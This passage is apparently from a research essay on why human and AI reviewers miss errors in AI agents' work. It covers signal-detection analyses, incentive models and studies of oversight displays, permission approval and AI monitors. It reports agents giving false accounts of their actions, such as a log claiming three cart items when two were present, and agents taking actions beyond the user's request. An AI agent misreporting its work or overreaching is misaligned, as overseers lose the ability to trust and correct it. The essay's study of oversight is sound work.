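The checking model assumes that the reviewer cares about a missed error as much as the person who has to deal with it does. If reviewers count only a tenth of the 600 minutes, p† rises from 0.85% to 10%, and they should stop checking any agent that errs in 10% of its tasks or fewer. Their employer might then try to give them an incentive to check, but Bastani and Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

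The employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer checked, only whether the finished work was right. Suppose the employer pays a bonus for each correct result, and a check takes ten minutes and finds any error. If the agent errs in 10% of tasks, checking changes the result only one time in ten, so the bonus must be worth at least 100 minutes of the reviewer's time for checking to be worthwhile. If the agent errs in 1% of tasks, the bonus must be worth at least 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The employer also has to pay it on almost every task, because almost every result is correct even when nobody checks.

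Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of this result. When pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, keeping effort above any fixed level requires an expected payment of at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. Paying only for a random sample of checked tasks doesn't avoid this, because the AI is right on nearly all of those too. Under more complicated rules based on accuracy, such as a bonus for exceeding a target, the minimum payment for risk-neutral reviewers grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. That may be much slower, since a drop in p from 10% to 1% only doubles the logarithm, but the payment still has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

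The checking model also gives the same 1/p relationship. The best checking time depends on p(D − R), so when errors become ten times rarer, D − R must become ten times larger for a reviewer to check as long as before. In the example, to keep the hit rate at 92% when the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, a missed error would have to matter to the reviewer as much as 5,910 minutes of their own time instead of 600.

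These results depend on what reviewers want and what the employer can do. In the model of Yin and colleagues, reviewers weigh only pay against effort, and pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. A fine for each missed error would cost the employer very little, but it would have to equal 1,000 minutes' pay to justify a ten-minute check at a 1% error rate, and few people would accept such a contract. Real reviewers may also fear being fired or care about the customer. Wharton warns in its summary of the research that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This is plausible, but the model can't establish it because its reviewers respond only to pay and effort.

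According to the same summary, a rational manager may respond by delaying adoption of the better tool, accepting its occasional failures without review, or choosing a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes a similar argument to Athey and colleagues (2020), who showed that workers may put less effort into learning what they need to know when an AI frequently makes the decision. An organisation could therefore do better by leaving the decision to people or investing less in the AI's reliability.

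The summary also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, and the checking model shows why this might help. Suppose an agent makes two errors in 100 tasks. A reviewer who doesn't know where the errors are should check each task for 4.3 minutes, about seven hours in all, and will find 58% of the errors. If the agent still makes two errors, but always among ten tasks the reviewer can recognise, the error rate in those ten is 20%. The reviewer should then check only those ten, for about 16 minutes each, and will find 96% of the errors in under three hours.

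### Telling less checking from a stricter criterion

The AI reviewer's log showed that it missed errors because it hadn't checked for them. Most studies of human reviewers record only what the reviewers flagged. In those records, less checking can look like lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion, depending on where reviewers save effort.

A reviewer can save effort by stopping sooner on every item. In the worked example, the hit rate fell from 92% at a 10% error rate to 15% at a 1% error rate. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sound drafts in both cases, d′ calculated with the standard formulas falls sharply, even though the reviewer understands the work as well as before.

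Another way to check less is to glance at everything but investigate only what looks suspicious. Suppose the first glance has a d′ of 2, and the reviewer at first investigates everything above the midpoint between flawed and sound items. Investigation confirms every real error and wrongly confirms 5% of suspicions about sound work. To save time, the reviewer then raises the threshold for investigating by one standard deviation. They open far fewer items, yet the d′ of their final decisions barely changes, and the change in their performance looks almost entirely like a shift in criterion.

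| How the reviewer saves effort | Errors caught | Sound items flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops sooner on every item: before | 92% | 1% | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Stops sooner on every item: after | 15% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Investigates fewer suspicious items: before | 84% | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Investigates fewer suspicious items: after | 50% | 0.1% | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found a large shift in c without a reliable loss of d′. This counts against observers stopping much sooner on every visual search display, but it does not rule out a selective drop in effort. For example, a programmer who glances at a code change and runs the tests only if something seems odd could show the same pattern while doing much less work. Brief displays also leave little to investigate after the first look.

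Researchers can use review times to help separate these explanations by comparing how long reviewers spend on sound items that they accept. Average time per item is less useful because it falls as errors become rarer, even if checking stays the same, since reviewers have fewer errors to write up. A reviewer who checks every item for 5 minutes and spends another 20 writing up each error averages 15 minutes per item if half are flawed, and 5.4 minutes if 2% are (assuming they find every error). If the time spent on accepted sound items drops along with the hit rate, the reviewer has probably been checking less, but if it stays the same while the hit rate drops, a stricter criterion is more likely.

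Shorter times don't prove that reviewers check less, though. A reviewer who expects sound work may need less evidence to feel sure that an item is fine, and so reach that answer sooner while examining each piece of evidence just as carefully. Practice also lowers κ, which lets reviewers find as many errors in less time. A long time can be misleading too, if the reviewer left the window open while answering email.

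Review times for missed errors can also suggest why the reviewer missed them. A reviewer who spends no longer on the flawed items they accept than on the sound ones probably noticed nothing unusual. One who spends noticeably longer may have seen something odd and decided it was harmless.

A stronger test is to fix the amount of checking and see whether the hit rate still falls when errors become rare. The "speeding tickets" in the experiment by Wolfe's group slowed observers down but didn't ensure that they used the extra time to search. In agent review, an experimenter could require reviewers to open the same records and run the same tests at every error rate. Any remaining difference in hit rates would have to come from how reviewers attended to the evidence or judged it.

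## The case that reviewers miss errors because they never see the evidence

A reviewer can check for a long time and still miss an error if none of the checks could have exposed it. The office manager might open the shared budget file, confirm that it is the latest version and read every figure twice, and still not discover that one of the four addresses belongs to a stranger. Reviewers may therefore miss errors because they often don't open the record or run the test that would reveal them, however common errors are. If so, rarity might make detection worse but would be a secondary cause, and detection would still be poor in an experiment where errors were common.

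*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. Anyone can quickly check a proposed route through a maze, but a list of the factors behind a recommendation rarely shows whether the recommendation is right. In Lijo's checking model, each extra minute of checking raises the chance of finding an error, but this is true only if the check could reveal that error.

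The best evidence comes from two studies of people reviewing agents, *Looks Fine to Me* and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Neither argues against the low-prevalence effect, and *Looks Fine to Me* compares some of its results to automation complacency.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did their six tasks with the coding agent in two rounds of three. Each round had one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a defect that made the supplied checks fail. A function had to pass those checks before participants could submit it, but the researchers told them the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. After the first round, they saw the results for their three solutions.

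Participants easily identified the visible failures, but they resolved only 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, although most of the functions were flawed from the start.

Success depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable function in which the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so that it merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. The right input would easily expose either defect. In the billing task, a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not show anything wrong.

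The researchers used participants' messages, test inputs and activity logs to work out how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| Furthest point reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
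| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In 28 of those 34, the participant did more checking than the study required but checked the wrong things, so low effort alone does not explain the misses. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, so the system that had made the mistake also chose what to test.

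An error-detection study would count the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix as hits, which gives a hit rate of 32 in 71, or 45%. This rate depends on how often participants obtained revealing evidence and how often they then recognised the defect, two factors similar to the two thresholds in visual search. Participants obtained revealing evidence in 37 tasks (52%), including two in which they fixed the defect without a targeted test, and recognised the defect in 32 of those 37 (86%). If they had recognised every defect they had evidence of, the hit rate would have risen only to 52%. If they had obtained the evidence in every task and recognised the defect as often as they did in those 37, the hit rate would have been 86%. The 86% estimate is optimistic, because the people who found the right test were probably more skilled or had an easier defect.

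The split also depends on what counts as seeing the evidence. The faulty code was in the editor the whole time, and a participant who silently read the wrong comparison and thought it looked fine would leave much the same log as one who never read that line. Eye tracking did not settle which had happened, because general gaze patterns did not reliably separate resolved from unresolved tasks. The coding also involved judgment, and a second researcher who independently coded about a quarter of the sample agreed with the first 75% of the time. Some of the 34 tasks may therefore belong with the errors that participants saw and misjudged.

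Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Longer checking may have helped them find the defects, but part of the extra time may have come from fixing the defects they found. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on resolved tasks (62%, compared with 43% on unresolved ones), which is consistent with more reading and thinking, though people also pause for other reasons.

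*Looks Fine to Me* does not report how often participants objected to the correct functions, so readers can't calculate d′ or c. If participants had wrongly objected to 2% of correct functions, a hit rate of 45% would give a d′ of 1.9 and a c of 1.1, which would suggest that they could recognise bad code but were reluctant to object. If they had objected to 30%, the same hit rate would give a d′ of only 0.4, meaning they could barely tell good code from bad.

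### Reading the record of a web agent

The three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and shows the user its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents could get different prices. Only two people noticed this, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

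The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met. The full record was available with all three.

| Summary | Flawed answers judged correctly | Sound answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
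|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page. But the comparison is rough, because each summary came with its own tasks and participants judged only 12 sound answers with each. They could also reply that they had insufficient information, which counted as correct for some tasks, so the percentages don't convert cleanly into d′ and c.

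For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with highlights and links into the full record. Participants judged four finished answers with this display and four with the standard one, and two answers in each set were wrong. This time participants had to answer yes or no, so false alarms can be counted. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

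| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sound answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a flawed answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a flawed answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, which the researchers describe as no meaningful improvement (Hedges' g = 0.18). Participants found the same number of errors with both displays, and the entire difference in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms with the new one. They found errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero.

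With a common small-sample correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, d′ is 1.4 and c is 0.6 for the standard display, and d′ is 2.2 and c is 1.0 for the new display. Two answers account for the whole difference, so these values are not good evidence that the new display improved sensitivity. The more useful result is that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, even though half of all the answers they saw were wrong.

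The design of the new display may explain why it did not help people find more errors. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own account of the run. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants often checked things that were easy to confirm, such as arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere in the run. Some also suspected that the agent had overlooked better sources, but a record of what an agent did cannot show what it would have found on a page it never opened. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which the researchers suggest may have made the results for the two displays more similar.

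In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different display, which turned each finished run into a graph. Users could open any step, look at its inputs and outputs, and run it again. Twenty regular users of AI agents detected errors better with the graph than without it, and succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. Some errors were difficult or impossible to identify from the final output alone. However, every run in the review tasks contained an error, so a participant who rejected every run would have scored perfectly. The study therefore can't show whether the graph made people better at telling good runs from bad ones or just more suspicious.

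### Errors in plain view

Some errors go unnoticed even when everything a reviewer needs is on one screen. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the result doesn't meet a stated condition. Each programmer judged ten assertions, half of them incorrect, with the function and its description alongside. The task involved no agent and no long record to search.

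The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. If a hit means identifying an incorrect assertion, the hit rate was 49% and the false-alarm rate was 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3. The programmers could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, and they tended to judge assertions correct even though half were wrong.

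One could argue that the programmers still lacked the decisive evidence. One of the functions returned the numbers that two lists had in common, and its incorrect assertion failed only if the first list contained a repeated number. None of the examples on the screen had such a list, so a programmer had to think of one. Anyone who did not was in much the same position as someone who never ran the test that would reveal the error. Ten other programmers, who explained their reasoning aloud, often compared the parts of an assertion directly with the documentation, which can miss this kind of flaw.

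But stretching the explanation this far makes it hard to refute, because almost any misjudgment could then be described as a failure to produce evidence. The explanation is more useful when restricted to evidence that someone else could have shown the reviewer, such as an unopened screenshot or the output of a test. Under that definition, the assertion study shows that people can have the relevant material and still miss about half of the errors. *EduPanel* also suggests that seeing a problem may not be enough. Its experts caught 44% of planted errors, with a 10% false-alarm rate, and often disagreed with the AI's rating without revising their own.

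### Confidence after a miss

A test that cannot expose a defect will pass whether or not the defect is there, so confidence is a poor indicator of whether someone has detected it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their confidence that their final function met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 silent-defect tasks they failed to resolve (79%).

In the first round, participants' average confidence was 4.30 when they resolved a silent defect and 4.12 when they did not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The share of participants who resolved a defect ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, but average confidence ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5. Seeing their first-round results did not reliably make participants less confident in the second round.

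Reviewers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for the rest. The 16 people who resolved only one of the two silent defects rated their checking almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they resolved. But a high rating did not identify people who generally checked more than others. An employer could learn something from a reviewer who reports checking less than usual, but not much from comparing two reviewers' ratings.

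Extra information can also raise confidence without improving detection. With the new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (4.8 out of 7) than when they correctly rejected one (4.2). With the standard display, the averages were 3.6 and 3.5. Confidence in wrongly accepted answers was much higher with the new display than with the standard one (g = 0.85), but this estimate is based on 11 misses per display, and its confidence interval starts at 0.01. The researchers suspect that wrongly awarded green ticks contributed to the increase.

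Kaufman and Murali found a similar problem with comments explaining what each assertion did. The comments did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to less accurate judgments than good comments did, but raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 without a comment.

### What rarity could add

Reviewers who miss many errors when errors are common could still miss a larger share when errors are rare. None of these studies compared a high error rate with a low one, so they can't show how much prevalence matters.

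Hit rates fall when targets are rare, even in visual searches that are already hard. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, observers found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one, but only 40% when 10% did. False alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 or 2.4 at both prevalences, while the criterion (c) rises from about 0.9 to between 1.4 and 1.5. The observers became less willing to report a target, even though they had already missed many at the higher prevalence.

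The same could happen to a reviewer who often lacks the decisive evidence. Suppose the agent in *Looks Fine to Me* had rarely made mistakes. If participants still obtained revealing evidence for 52% of defects but recognised only 60% of those defects instead of 86%, their hit rate would drop from 45% to 31%. If they also ran fewer targeted tests and obtained evidence for only 35% of defects, it would drop to 21%. The 60% and 35% figures are invented to illustrate how the two causes multiply.

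But some misses should not depend on prevalence. A beginner who doesn't know that back-to-back classes need a separate test will not run that test, however often the agent fails. Rarity can therefore reduce only how often the beginner catches other errors.

Two results from *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that expecting errors does affect how people use evidence. The first is that participants improved between rounds. They did some extra checking in about 91% of silent-defect tasks in both rounds, but in the second round they more often found the right test and more often understood its result.

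| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Produced revealing evidence through a targeted test | 15 of 36 | 20 of 35 |
| Recognised the defect after producing the evidence | 11 of 15 | 19 of 20 |

After adjusting for differences between tasks, the researchers found a significant increase in the share of defects recognised (p = 0.005), but not in the share for which participants produced evidence (p = 0.078). Participants learned between the rounds how many of their solutions were wrong. One said that this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly, as one would expect from someone who had raised their estimate of the error rate. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone who did the second round had seen the first-round results.

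The second result is that participants resolved silent defects more often right after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent wrote one correct function in between. The difference was significant in a test that compared participants (p = 0.046) and after adjusting for the difficulty of each task (p = 0.020). The researchers suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful, and that one success may be enough to restore their trust.

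The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and the counts are very small. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that they met before the visible failure in the same round. If the warning had merely worn off, one would expect participants to resolve about four of the 11 defects, but they resolved only one. The gap between 50% and 9% may therefore reflect an unusually poor result from six people as much as any benefit of the warning. Everyone saw a visible failure in the first round, so the 39% includes second-round participants who had already had a warning. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 13 of 35 is 37%, but the paper gives 40% for all silent defects that came after a visible failure.

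A larger study would be needed to show whether one correct result is enough to make reviewers less careful. If it is, the effect would matter most for reliable agents, because nearly all their errors come right after a correct result. For example, if errors are independent and occur in 2% of tasks, the task just before an error is correct 98% of the time.

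## Whether sensitivity or bias changes when AI output is reviewed

Researchers need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to tell a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity. Few studies of AI output report both, and in some that do, the reviewer is looking for something other than an AI error.

### People approving an agent's actions

In the permission study by Yan, 34 participants allowed or denied each of the agent's 18 actions. If blocking an action that went beyond the user's request counts as a hit, and blocking a required action counts as a false alarm, participants had 142 hits in 238 chances (60%) and about 22 false alarms in 374 (6%). That gives a d′ of 1.8 and a c of 0.7, so they could usually recognise overreach but leaned toward approving. With 39% of actions flawed and both mistakes equally bad, the ideal c at this d′ would be about 0.25, a weaker lean toward approving.

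Part of this lean toward approval comes from one action, the agent's offer to call the airport to confirm the user's flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Without that action, the hit rate is 68% and c is 0.55. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, whether or not the participant minded, so some of these "misses" may be deliberate choices. But people's wishes were not stable. Members of another group, who wrote permission rules in advance, approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

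Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that can look harmless on their own. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

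Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the reported counts.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests denied | Legitimate requests denied | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
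| The user's instruction and a log of earlier events as well | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

People with more information were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and were also more inclined to deny requests. The difference between the third and fourth displays is uncertain. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth than with the third, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The analyses were exploratory and not preregistered.

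The fall in c may not mean that people's standards changed. Two thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only because of earlier steps, which the short description did not show. Suppose people with the fourth display lost the evidence for half of the unsafe requests and denied those requests only as often as legitimate ones. They would then deny 45% of unsafe requests and 14% of legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of 0.95. Their c would rise from 0.19 to 0.60, even though no one demanded stronger evidence. Missing evidence could therefore explain much of why people who saw the short description seemed reluctant to deny requests.

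The next table adds three studies of people reviewing AI output, all from earlier sections. In each, the signal is an error or an unauthorised action, and d′ and c are calculated from the two rates with no small-sample correction.

| Study | Share flawed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali, AI-written assertions | 50% | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, standard display | 50% | 54% | 8% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
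| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| *EduPanel*, AI ratings of teaching | 25% | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The criterion c is positive in every row, although at least a quarter of the items were flawed. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, only the *EduPanel* experts had good reason to lean so far toward "fine", since their ideal c was about 1.0. Across the table, c doesn't rise steadily as errors become rarer, but this is weak evidence against a prevalence effect because the tasks and people also differ between rows.

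Yan's study also incidentally compares two error rates. In another group, an AI model passed eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants faced a prevalence of 70% instead of 39%, so the low-prevalence effect should have led them to block a larger share of the overreaching actions. They blocked 54%, compared with 60% in the group that judged everything. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and participants could learn little about the error rate from ten decisions. The instructions also differed. Yan told the referral group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which should have made people more suspicious but may instead have reassured them that the assistant was careful.

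### What an approval rate can't show

Companies that use agents can easily count how often people approve their actions. The approval rate is

A = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

and so it combines the prevalence of errors with both of the reviewer's rates. Different reviewers can produce the same figure. In the table, each reviewer sees 1,000 actions, 20 of them flawed.

| Reviewer | Flawed actions caught | Sound actions flagged | Approval rate |
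|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches half of the errors | 10 | 10 | 98% |
| Reads nothing and flags one action in 50 at random | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 | 98% |

Someone who approves everything unread has an approval rate of 100%, only two points higher.

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose approvals rise from 90% to 98% over a year. The agent's error rate may have dropped from 10% to 2% while the reviewer made no mistakes. Or the agent may still fail 10% of the time, and the reviewer may now catch only a fifth of its errors.

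An approval rate is informative when the error rate is known independently. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of items they flag, so if they approve a fraction A of items and a fraction p contain errors, their hit rate is at most (1 − A)/p. For example, if people approve 98% of an agent's actions and an audit finds that 10% are flawed, they catch at most 20% of the errors.

People who judged every action in Yan's study approved 73% of them, as did people who saw only the short description in the study by Hossain and colleagues. But the first group blocked 60% of bad actions and the second blocked 45%. The approval rates and the known shares of bad actions alone show only that these hit rates were at most 69% and 53%.

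### Radiologists at two cancer rates

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compares readings at low and high prevalence, although the readers were looking for cancer, not AI errors. The study used mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish hospital's archive, half of whom had a cancer diagnosis within two years. The low-prevalence readings were the original screening decisions, made when cancer was rare. Three radiologists shared the new, high-prevalence readings, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. In the original screening and both sets of new readings, two people read each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged, so d′ and c describe the two-reader procedure, not an individual reader.

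| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Half-cancer set, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Half-cancer set, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The criterion was much stricter in ordinary screening, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. The new readers did not know the proportion of cancers, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that these readers gradually noticed it was high and adjusted their criterion without meaning to. As in the earlier mammography comparison, the new readers also had no real patients to recall, so prevalence may explain only part of the shift.

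Sensitivity was much higher in this comparison when cancer was rare, whereas the visual-search meta-analysis found no reliable change. The difference probably has causes other than rarity. The original readers were different people, who knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies that the new readers couldn't see. Some of the women were also diagnosed because the original readers had recalled them, which makes the original decisions look more accurate. Alternatively, sensitivity may have stayed the same, and the standard formula may have given the wrong estimate because cancers vary more in appearance than healthy tissue. But a single model of this kind would fit both pairs of rates only if the curve for cancers were nearly three times as wide as the curve for healthy tissue.

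Adding AI moved the radiologists toward the AI system's own rates. On its own, the system flagged 69% of cancers and 4% of healthy women, using a threshold that researchers had set to match ordinary screening. After seeing its output, the radiologists withdrew 168 flags and added six. Fifty-seven of the withdrawn flags were on women who had cancer. The final decisions caught 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Mean reading time also fell from 21 seconds to 13, so sensitivity, criterion and reading time changed together. Practice may explain part of the time saved, because the radiologists always read with AI second.

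### When the aid is wrong

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, studied what happens when an AI aid makes a mistake. Across four experiments, 152 people without medical training searched mammograms for simulated cancers. Each person saw 300 images, 30 of them with a cancer, and got no feedback during the test. A message beside the image could say that a cancer was present or likely. The message flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

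Participants missed more cancers when the aid had failed to flag them, and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a healthy image. The aid's message strongly affected the criterion but had no significant overall effect on d′ (p = 0.10). The difference in misses was larger when the aid gave a message for every image, including those it classified as clear, than when it marked only suspected cancers. In one of the four experiments, participants instead missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

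They describe these results as over-reliance, but some of the shift was justified. A flagged image had an 18% chance of containing a cancer (20 of 110), and an unflagged one had a 5% chance (10 of 190). An observer who knew this should set the criterion lower for flagged images than for unflagged ones by ln 4/d′, or about 0.7 if d′ is 2. Only a larger shift would show that people trusted the aid too much. The participants did not know how accurate the aid was, so they had to guess how far to follow it.

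Prevalence stayed at 10% throughout, so the experiments can't show what happens as cancers become rarer. The aid was wrong about 100 of the 300 images, so its errors were common even though cancers were rare. In agent review, the closest parallel is an automated check that passes a flawed step. If reviewers respond to the check as these participants did to the aid, they would be less willing to flag that step than if the check had raised a warning.

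### Advice and the evidence threshold

An AI system can also support a judgment without recommending an answer. Benk and Miller compared recommendations with a "hypothesis-driven" design, which let people explore the evidence and its uncertainty and draw their own conclusions. A hit in their word task meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI error.

Accuracy was similar with both designs, but the criterion (c) differed. Compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower when an explanation was added, and 0.09 lower with the hypothesis-driven design. The last difference was not significant (p = 0.137). People took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with the hypothesis-driven design and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

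The contrast with the hypothesis-driven design is clearer for recommendations with explanations than for plain ones, where the gap is 0.10, or roughly one and a half standard errors. Each person also made only ten test decisions. The lower criterion was not obviously harmful, because the baseline c was about 1.2 and recommendations moved a very cautious group somewhat closer to the midpoint. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but did not differ in c, which suggests that knowledge alone would not protect a reviewer from such a shift.

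People sometimes resist AI advice instead. *Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets covering tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment, people rejected 80% of its wrong advice but also 66% of its correct advice. Treating wrong advice as the signal gives a d′ of 0.4 and a c of −0.6, a strong lean toward rejecting advice.

But those rates leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed, sometimes on a wrong answer. If people kept every answer they shared with the AI, they rejected about 45% of all its wrong answers and 18% of all its correct ones. This gives a d′ of 0.8 and a c of 0.5, a bias toward accepting. Whether the same people look distrustful or trusting depends on which cases are counted. This matters for agents because people who delegate a task often have not worked out an answer of their own that could differ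 from the agent's.

### AI models as reviewers

Chen and colleagues tested five AI models on 19 restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria. Each one either met them all or broke one. They varied the procedural trace, a written account of the steps that the recommending AI claimed to have taken. The table combines the five models' results for the version in which the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

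| Trace | Errors rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed account with an explicit claim to have verified the broken criterion | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

False alarms, or rejections of correct work, rose by 21 percentage points when the models saw a detailed trace instead of none, while d′ changed little. Longer traces biased the models toward rejecting work. Labelling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of rejecting correct work by about two thirds, but some models still rejected more of it as the trace grew longer. The effect varied a lot between models. One rejected 58% of correct work without a trace and 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates for two Claude models rose by only 8 and 11 points.

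The models caught nearly every error from the start, so the experiment could show almost no improvement in detection. The customer review that exposed the error was also always in front of them, so the result does not show how a trace affects errors that a reviewer has to search for, where a convincing account could do the most harm. When a reviewer catches every error, d′ also depends on the correction for perfect scores. If the models had caught every error in ten times as many judgments, with the same false-alarm rate, d′ for the detailed account would have been about 3.3 instead of 2.66. "Almost unchanged" therefore describes sensitivity only loosely, because the experiment could barely measure it.

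These models leaned toward rejecting, whereas the people in the earlier table leaned toward accepting. The AI model that screened actions in Yan's study was also cautious, referring all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 required ones to a person. Neither study had people and models make the same decision. The instructions may also explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues told their models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims.

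An AI reviewer's sensitivity can change as well. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested AI monitors that decide whether an agent made a choice its user should hear about. Half the cases warranted an alert. A method that grounds the monitor's judgment in evidence generally raised the detection rate and lowered false alarms, a combination that a shift in the criterion alone can't produce.

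The amount of checking can matter more than sensitivity or bias. The AI reviewer that Lijo misled about the error rate missed errors because it made fewer lookups. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups at zero, one, three or nine, the reviewer caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors.

### Which changes have appeared in which reviewers

| Reviewer | What differed | Criterion | Sensitivity | Checking |
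|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in visual search | Prevalence | Stricter when targets are rare | No reliable change | Searches end sooner when targets are rare |
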